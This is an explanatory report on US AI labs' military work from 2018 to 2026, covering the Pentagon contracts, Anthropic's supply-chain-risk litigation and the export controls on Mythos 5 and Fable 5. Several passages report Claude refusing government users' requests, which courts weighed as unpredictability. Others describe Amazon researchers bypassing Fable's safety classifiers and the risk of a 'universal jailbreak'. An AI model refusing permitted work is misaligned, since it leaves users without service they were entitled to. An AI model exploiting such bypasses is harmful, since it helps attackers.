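| OpenAI (changed January 2024) | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | Do not use the service to "harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons" |

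In 2018 Google promised to weigh benefits against risks for technologies that might cause harm, but it ruled out weapons whatever their benefits. Its new principles dropped that prohibition, so Google now weighs everything the same way and makes the judgment itself. It kept a commitment to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The executives attributed the update partly to the spread of AI and new international standards, and partly to geopolitics. They described a global competition for leadership in AI, said democracies should lead, and called on companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". Google's 2018 principles did not mention rivalry between countries.

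Google's employees had less influence by then. The company had fired dozens of them in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. OpenAI had also changed its rules, which strengthened the argument that other companies were doing the same work.

### What the labs asked the White House for

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its new AI Action Plan should include. OpenAI (2025) replied in March with a fifteen-page submission. In the first paragraph it warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It then used the rivalry with China to support requests on five subjects, several of which had little to do with defense.

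The first was state regulation. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures and argued that such laws would burden American companies and be hard to enforce against Chinese ones. It proposed that labs voluntarily give the federal government information and access to their models in exchange for relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. The government would also give them classified intelligence about threats, easier routes to contracts and "strong protections" for the information they shared.

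Under OpenAI's proposed trade, officials would have received information in confidence, and no state could have required a lab to publish it. OpenAI's example of a state rule to override was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans, with some redactions.

Fortune (2025) noted that the offer was not very generous, because most leading companies had already agreed to voluntary government testing under President Biden. OpenAI had also reversed its position since May 2023, when Altman told the Senate that the government should license powerful models.

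OpenAI, which publishers and authors were suing over its training data, told the White House that the right to train on copyrighted work was a matter of national security. It argued that Chinese developers would use the data anyway, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". It also wanted faster permits for its data centers, possibly including a national security waiver from environmental review, and proposed that the government use the Defense Production Act to move data center turbines and transformers to the front of manufacturers' queues. The act gives officials power over companies, as Hegseth reminded Anthropic a year later, but companies can also ask officials to use that power on their behalf.

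OpenAI also asked for export rules that would let more countries buy chips freely while excluding China. Its remaining requests were for quicker security clearances for its offices and funding for custom models trained on classified data.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) was milder, but it too welcomed the administration's goal of global AI dominance. Google asked for a single national framework for frontier models that would focus on national security and override state laws. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reports that Google also wanted "balanced" export controls and partnerships with the national laboratories. Anthropic's submission cited the same rivalry with China, but to ask for tighter chip controls and more government testing of models rather than fewer rules.

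The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #11*, called the opening of OpenAI's document "full jingoism" and read the document as a request for immunity. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues more generally that companies and officials both use the fear of losing to China to justify giving up safety rules, and he quotes OpenAI and Google among his examples. His article is good evidence that this argument was common by 2025, but he doesn't count how often the labs made it in earlier years, so the article can't show how quickly their language changed.

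Abiri also thinks the argument fails on its own terms. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead of a few months gained by dropping safety rules would soon be worth nothing. OpenAI concluded from the same shrinking gap that America should not slow its companies down at all. The disagreement depends largely on whether a brief lead can bring a lasting advantage, and neither had strong evidence about that.

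In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the labs had wanted, but it did not become law. In October OpenAI (2025) again cited competition with China, this time to support its requests for more electricity. It told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51.

By February 2026 OpenAI's staff were writing about military power in a more scholarly way. For *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures about how AI might change deterrence and the balance of power. In one of their examples, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 the field has made a century of progress at the old rate. The United States relies on its missile submarines being hard to find,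 and by then the last of the twelve new ones it plans would not yet have gone on its first deployment. Pruet and colleagues do not predict this, and they stress how uncertain everyone they interviewed was.

The paper is much more careful than the 2025 submission and does not ask for a law or a subsidy. It does give the labs a large role, saying that officials will depend on information from AI companies as Cold War planners depended on nuclear scientists. One question it leaves open is whether computing power will become a decisive national resource. OpenAI would benefit a good deal if officials decided that it will.

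### The contracts, and the lawsuit that revealed them

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) described the work only as developing "agentic AI workflows", meaning software that carries out tasks in several steps, for "a variety of mission areas". The Pentagon was already supplying AI models to its staff through systems including the Maven Smart System, which came from Project Maven, the project that had continued without Google.

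The public learned much more in September 2026, when The Intercept published more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

All four contracts also had a clause on sharing information in both directions. The companies would brief the Pentagon on how their best models performed and what they expected future models to do. They would also forecast the risks of their upcoming products, so that the military could "avoid strategic surprise". Google would report on how America's adversaries were using AI. In return, the labs could receive briefings on military missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". That phrase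 suggests officials hoped to influence what the labs released, though the briefings would not give them the power to block a release.

These clauses made disclosure to government a routine part of the labs' business eleven months before Trump's order on early access. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer formerly at OpenAI, objected that a company has a conflict of interest when it assesses the dangers of its own products, and that the labs' forecasts so far had offered little evidence. Independent experts could not check the forecasts disclosed under these clauses, because the labs gave them to the Pentagon and not to the public.

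The contracts grew over time, and the government redacted its descriptions of the added work, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026 has an entirely redacted section headed "System Oversight". The Google and xAI documents have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, so the absence may mean little. The OpenAI amendment also allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. OpenAI had said publicly that it would send engineers to help the government, but not where they might work. When The Intercept (2026) asked the company for specific contract language in March, a spokeswoman sent links to Altman's earlier statements.

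The most disputed document concerns refusals. AI models decline some requests, such as those for help hurting someone. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a version of OpenAI's contract labeled P00003 called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003 that day.

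OpenAI replied that it had "never agreed" to such language. Its spokesman said the document was an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the clause, and that the signed contract omits it. The Pentagon also said the document was a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle contacted OpenAI.

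OpenAI may well be right, since two versions of an amendment can have the same number during negotiations. The Pentagon could settle the question by releasing the signed text. Both sides accept that the military asked for the clause. If OpenAI did refuse, that reflected well on the company, but the public learned of it only because a news organization had sued.

OpenAI's published rules have become harder to use as a check on its contracts. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, or the use of force without appropriate human judgment. It does not rule out offensive military operations or help with choosing targets, and it says that appropriate judgment need not mean a human decision about each action. Its decisions on particular projects are supposed to build up a kind of case law, which it promises to share "with the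 company" but does not promise to publish. Under the usage policy in force since 20 November 2026, ordinary customers may not use the models for weapons or, without approval, for national security. Approved partners can get exceptions, whose terms need not be public.

### Who drew in whom

On one reading, the state drew the labs into military work. Pentagon officials were discussing military uses of language models in 2023, before OpenAI changed its policy, and they had money and clearances to offer. By the time the labs wrote to the White House in March 2025, Trump's officials had made clear that beating China was a priority, and OpenAI put a quotation from Trump's executive order at the top of its submission. Companies that want something from an official tend to adopt the official's vocabulary without being told to.

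The money alone explains little, at least for Google. The contract could pay at most $200 million, and Google's parent company took in about $350 billion in 2024. Federal help with state laws, copyright and electricity was potentially worth far more to both companies. This supports the other reading, that the labs invoked national security to get what they wanted from the federal government. Copyright is the clearest case, because OpenAI would have needed to win that argument even if China had no AI companies.

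The labs also seem to have needed little persuading. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), based on a survey and interviews, found that business leaders at AI firms regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer but were put off by its slow and rigid purchasing. The sample included firms of all sizes, so it may not describe Google or OpenAI, but OpenAI made the same complaint in 2025, when it asked officials to remove obstacles to work it already wanted. It said that a security clearance for a company's facilities could take a year or more, and that approval to sell cloud software to the government took 12 to 18 months.

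Sincere belief probably played a part too. In July 2024, six months before Trump took office, Altman argued in a newspaper column that democracies had to stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. That makes it harder to dismiss the 2025 submission as flattery of a new administration, although the belief was also convenient for a company seeking government support.

The second reading better fits the years up to mid-2025, when OpenAI removed its ban so that it could discuss projects it wanted, and Google deleted its pledge before any known request. The first reading fits what came afterward, because once the companies were contractors, the Pentagon asked for more, including deployment on classified networks and, by OpenAI's account, models that would seldom refuse.

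## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic, like Google and OpenAI, had agreed to give up most of its restrictions on military work, but it would not let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened the company in person, and when it still refused, he designated it a supply-chain risk. A court in San Francisco has since ruled that he acted illegally, but a court in Washington, applying a different statute, has ruled that he acted legally.

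### From classified work to the ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the sequence of events, most of which neither side disputes. American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic says it began supporting the military in June 2024 and was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. Pentagon investigators vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In March 2026 Claude was the only AI system running in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*.

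Anthropic gave military users looser rules than the public, and by January 2026 those rules let them use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. The contract terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which the software would identify a target and launch a strike by itself. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

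In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. Officials told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of the restrictions but not the two prohibitions. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so other labs faced the same demand.

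The argument then became public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers reported on the negotiations. On 24 February he and Anthropic's head of policy met Hegseth. By her account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

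Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He wrote that if the company was unhelpful during those months, he would use his full power to make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences". Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in both courts.

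Hegseth never invoked the Defense Production Act, but Lin later counted his threat to do so against him because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it. The two threats don't strictly contradict each other, since a military that depends on a product has more reason to worry about who controls it. But Hegseth presented them as alternative responses to the same refusal, and he did not say at the meeting that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

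### What the designation does

Hegseth relied on two statutes. The older one lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from information systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an agency head bar a supplier from the agency's technology contracts and forbid contractors to use that supplier in their work for the agency. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told Pentagon offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into all current and future contracts.

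A defense contractor may still use Claude for its other customers. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive emphasized this limit and said the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Hegseth's post had gone much further, forbidding anyone who does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this, but by late August Hegseth had not withdrawn the post. Contractors had reason to take it seriously even if it was unlawful, because the Pentagon could quietly deny them their next contract.

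More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defense. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed to reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing. Lin gave this little weight because her court had already blocked the measures in March.

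CTV News reported that no American company had ever publicly received this designation. Congress wrote the older statute because it feared that foreign suppliers would hide malicious code in military systems, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The statute omits the hearing that a contractor normally gets before the government bars it. Lin thought Congress probably left it out because most hostile suppliers would be foreigners without a constitutional right to a hearing. The law gave Hegseth a faster and harsher remedy against an American company than canceling its contract.

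### The case for each side

Pentagon officials argued that a supplier should not decide how an elected government fights. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and voters can remove the president who commands it, but nobody elected Amodei. A commander who relies on Claude also needs to know before an operation that it will do the job. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at the 4 December meeting that the officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a Pentagon software supplier. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a Trump-allied think tank, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to a vendor that becomes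 critical to military missions while reserving control over lawful uses of its product.

Anthropic argued that a company may refuse to sell its technology for uses it thinks unsafe or wrong. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Before the designation, he assured officials that Anthropic had no objection to the use its executive had asked about. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Part of his argument on surveillance was that AI allows a kind of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind, so a promise to stay within existing law might not protect Americans from it. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it could not accept the two limits.

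Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere. The government's argument is a good reason to do so, especially since having to call a supplier during a battle would be absurd. It is a weaker reason to label the supplier a security threat, because officials also had to show that a company that openly insisted on two contract terms might tamper with its product.

### Two courts, two statutes

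| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The older defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might tamper with a system | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Actions under review | The designation, plus Trump's and Hegseth's posts | The exclusion under the 2018 act |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocks all the measures | 8 April: leaves the exclusion in force |
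| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Anthropic had to bring two cases because the 2018 act sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

In San Francisco, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced the result. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version first. The government did not rebut this.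 Its lawyers instead cited the risk that Anthropic might poison a future version, and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

Lin concluded that the statute covers covert sabotage and does not apply to a company for bargaining stubbornly. She also found that Hegseth had not given milder measures the real consideration the law requires, and had denied Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with the company. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude. Lin also said the Pentagon could still choose another vendor.

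The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that when the court refused to suspend the exclusion in April, with the United States at war with Iran, the judges weighed the military's need to choose its AI suppliers against what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

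Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it. He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority considered this ample support for finding a risk under the 2018 act, which covers saboteurs and anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. It rejected the speech claim because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for favoring AI regulation. The majority also thought the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

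The different statutes explain part of the disagreement. Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts, in which they called Anthropic "radical left" and arrogant, so she had stronger evidence of retaliation. But the two courts read the same events differently. In one incident, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Lin treated this as a minor problem that Anthropic had promptly fixed.

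The majority's reasoning could apply to every frontier lab, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and nobody can fully predict what any of these models will do. If that is enough to justify exclusion, a defense secretary could exclude almost any AI vendor he no longer trusted. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, writing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

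The full court had not decided whether to take the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch. The government had also appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon can still use the 2018 act to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin ruled against the older designation, the wider ban on contractors and the orders that agencies issued to carry out Trump's directive.

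### OpenAI's agreement

Late on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's post, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the contract included a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and a principle that humans are responsible for the use of force. Both sounded like the limits over which Anthropic had just lost its place.

OpenAI published some of the contract's wording the next day. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, the clause Anthropic had refused. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The surveillance limit also referred mainly to existing law. OpenAI argued that it had practical protections as well, because its models would run only in the cloud and not on weapons themselves, the company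 would keep its own safety filters, and employees with security clearances would stay involved.

Critics pointed out that American agencies can often buy data about people's movements and habits without a warrant, so a ban on unlawful surveillance might still permit a great deal of surveillance. On 2 March Altman announced new wording, under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use the models. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed its earlier announcement and that it had looked opportunistic.

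The revision brought OpenAI much closer to Anthropic on surveillance, although the word "intentionally" leaves room for argument. The weapons clause still depended on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. In a memo to his staff that leaked on 4 March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and some of the company's public statements lies. He apologized for the tone the next day. Outsiders can't settle the argument, because OpenAI has published only excerpts and the released copy of the February amendment is heavily redacted.

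The Pentagon accepted written limits from OpenAI within days of saying it would accept none from Anthropic. OpenAI's readiness to sign the "all lawful purposes" clause probably made those limits easier to accept. Officials may also have cared less about the limits than about who would interpret them, or about not appearing to give in to a company that had publicly defied them. Lin thought officials would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic too, after punishing it.

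### What the labs did next

Anthropic had loosened most of its military rules before Hegseth's ultimatum. He wanted concessions on the remaining two, but Anthropic has kept both through nine months of litigation and continued to speak publicly about them.

At the same time, Anthropic briefed other senior officials at several agencies about Mythos, its most capable model, before letting anyone outside the company use it. It later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with White House officials. News reports said that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model. Anthropic may have been trying to repair the relationship, but it had worked with security agencies for years and had its own reasons to want their help against hackers. Despite this cooperation, the government imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic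 models in June.

OpenAI said publicly that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But neither OpenAI nor Google filed a brief in its own name at the D.C. Circuit, though employees of both companies filed one in their personal capacities. Fifteen groups, including retired military officers and Catholic theologians, supported Anthropic there, and one supported the Pentagon. In the San Francisco case, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Trade associations in that case said their members feared similar treatment.

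The people who predicted this silence had taken Anthropic's side, and they don't name a lab that withdrew a criticism or dropped a contract term because of the designation. Such a lab would be unlikely to announce it. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that some were already quiet before he punished anyone, whether because they agreed with him or because they wanted the work.

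### Why the dispute was so public

Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) called the dispute "unusually public". Unlike Yahoo, Anthropic was under no gag order, so it could describe the demand. It could also discuss the two limits without revealing military secrets, because they were in ordinary contract terms. Anthropic had built its reputation on safety, so customers and employees would have noticed if it had quietly given in. Trump and Hegseth also wanted publicity. Lin concluded that they had announced the punishment on social media, before doing the paperwork, to make an example of the company.

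During the lawsuits that followed, the government filed its entire official record on the San Francisco court's public docket, including three months of emails between Michael and Amodei about their negotiations. The public could then compare what Michael wrote about Anthropic on 2 March with what he wrote to the company two days later. In Qwest's case, censorship had prevented outsiders from checking its claim of retaliation.

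Michael cited Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason to distrust it, and the D.C. Circuit let the exclusion stand. Other labs with similar objections now have good reason to raise them privately, or to accept the clause and negotiate the details afterward, as OpenAI did.

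## The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026

On 7 April 2026, about four weeks after it sued the Pentagon, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on the model's two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both from all customers. The public version stayed offline for 18 days.

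### What Anthropic published about Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave the model to companies that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before criminals or foreign governments had a similar tool. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the first partners. More than 40 other organizations also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic said it was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, but presented the decision to withhold the model as its own. OpenAI was preparing a similarly limited release, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

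Anthropic published a good deal about Mythos Preview, a model the public could not use. It released a system card, and on the same day its security researchers described the results of a month of testing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Engineers with no security training asked it in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and by morning it had written one that worked. It also found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD.

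Carlini and colleagues described only a few of these flaws in detail, because more than 99% were still unfixed and publishing them would have helped attackers. They conceded that this made their claims difficult to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes for some of the secret findings. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a document. Nobody can work backward from the hash to the document, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that it is the one the company had in April. The researchers promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's owner. Breit's promise of dated publication had served a similar purpose for the uranium physicists.

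Security researchers routinely keep quiet about a flaw until its owner has fixed it, so what Anthropic withheld was fairly ordinary. Anthropic also described publicly, and in detail, how dangerous its own product could be, which is much less common for a company.

### How Washington took the news

Some of Trump's allies think Anthropic brought the scrutiny on itself. Sacks, who now co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Sacks complained that this had "spiked the cortisol level", though he admitted there was some truth in the warning. "Cyber weapon" may be Sacks's paraphrase, since Anthropic's announcement presented the model mainly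 as a tool for defenders. But he seems to be right about the effect, as officials grew more worried after the warning, and on 2 June Trump signed his order on early access, Executive Order 14409.

That same day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company was offering Mythos Preview to about 150 more organizations. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government before the expansion. But according to Shortform's podcast summary, *World's First Trillionaire, Anthropic Fable Banned, The New Oligarchs, Iran Peace Deal* (2026), Sacks said Anthropic had widened access without consulting officials, and that one recipient was a South Korean company with suspected ties to China.

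On 9 June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, while anyone could use Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitored each Fable conversation, and if a request seemed to concern hacking or dangerous biology, a weaker model answered it instead. In its launch post, Anthropic warned that it was probably impossible to rule out a "universal jailbreak", meaning a technique that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. It added that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test.

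Within days, researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and Anthropic's main cloud supplier, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with officials including the treasury secretary on 11 June. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice about security risks.

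Accounts of what happened the next day conflict. A senior official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Anthropic had not taken the government's concerns seriously. Officials had apparently told the company that this launch would be the first test of the new executive order. According to Uren, an official also said that Anthropic had declined the administration's request to delay the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat.

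### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that Friday afternoon. It required the company to get a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not give evidence for this. Anthropic said officials had told it about a bypass only verbally.

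In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee. The order explicitly covered Anthropic's foreign employees. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, the Trump-allied think tank that criticized Anthropic over the Pentagon contract, estimates that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals. Some of them are permanent residents, whom the order would not have covered, but it probably still barred many of the people who built the models from using them.

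Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans. It had its customers' email addresses and payment details, but these don't show citizenship. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because a Canadian engineer working in Seattle also counts as a foreign person. A business account might also have dozens of users whom Anthropic could not identify. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone but left its older ones running. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it later changed its privacy policy so it could collect information on users' nationality.

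A limit on exports had thus led to the product's withdrawal inside the United States. Officials may have wanted this from the start. According to the source close to Anthropic, they had asked the company to take Fable down altogether before they sent the letter.

That evening Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it would comply but disagreed that a narrow bypass was reason enough to recall a product. It said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other companies' models could find them without any bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier models.

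Several outside experts agreed with Anthropic about the evidence. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had read an analysis of Amazon's research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. Officials may have had other evidence. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said CAISI, another part of the department, does such evaluations, but the government has not published one for Fable 5.

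### What Anthropic did to get the models back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and talked to officials every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted his letter, which cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases.

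Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Officials could look at the list of organizations getting it and decide whether they trusted them. Anybody could open an account and use Fable 5, so the government had to rely on that model's safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic had also tested several weaker models, including some of its own older ones and a Chinese one, and found that they could identify the flaws Fable had found. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report.

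If those tests are right, the new classifier removed very little danger. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of the government's opinion, and strong safeguards can still have a gap worth closing. But it suggests that Anthropic's promises to officials mattered at least as much as the new classifier.

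Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with company engineers to help them. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses of those safeguards, set up teams to work on the government's priorities, and provide a large amount of computing power for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation. Anthropic also agreed to show officials its threat intelligence reports, which describe how people misuse its models, before publishing them. This gives officials time to object, though Anthropic did not say they could edit or delay the reports.

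Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. No law required the department's approval for a model.

### Was the order legal?

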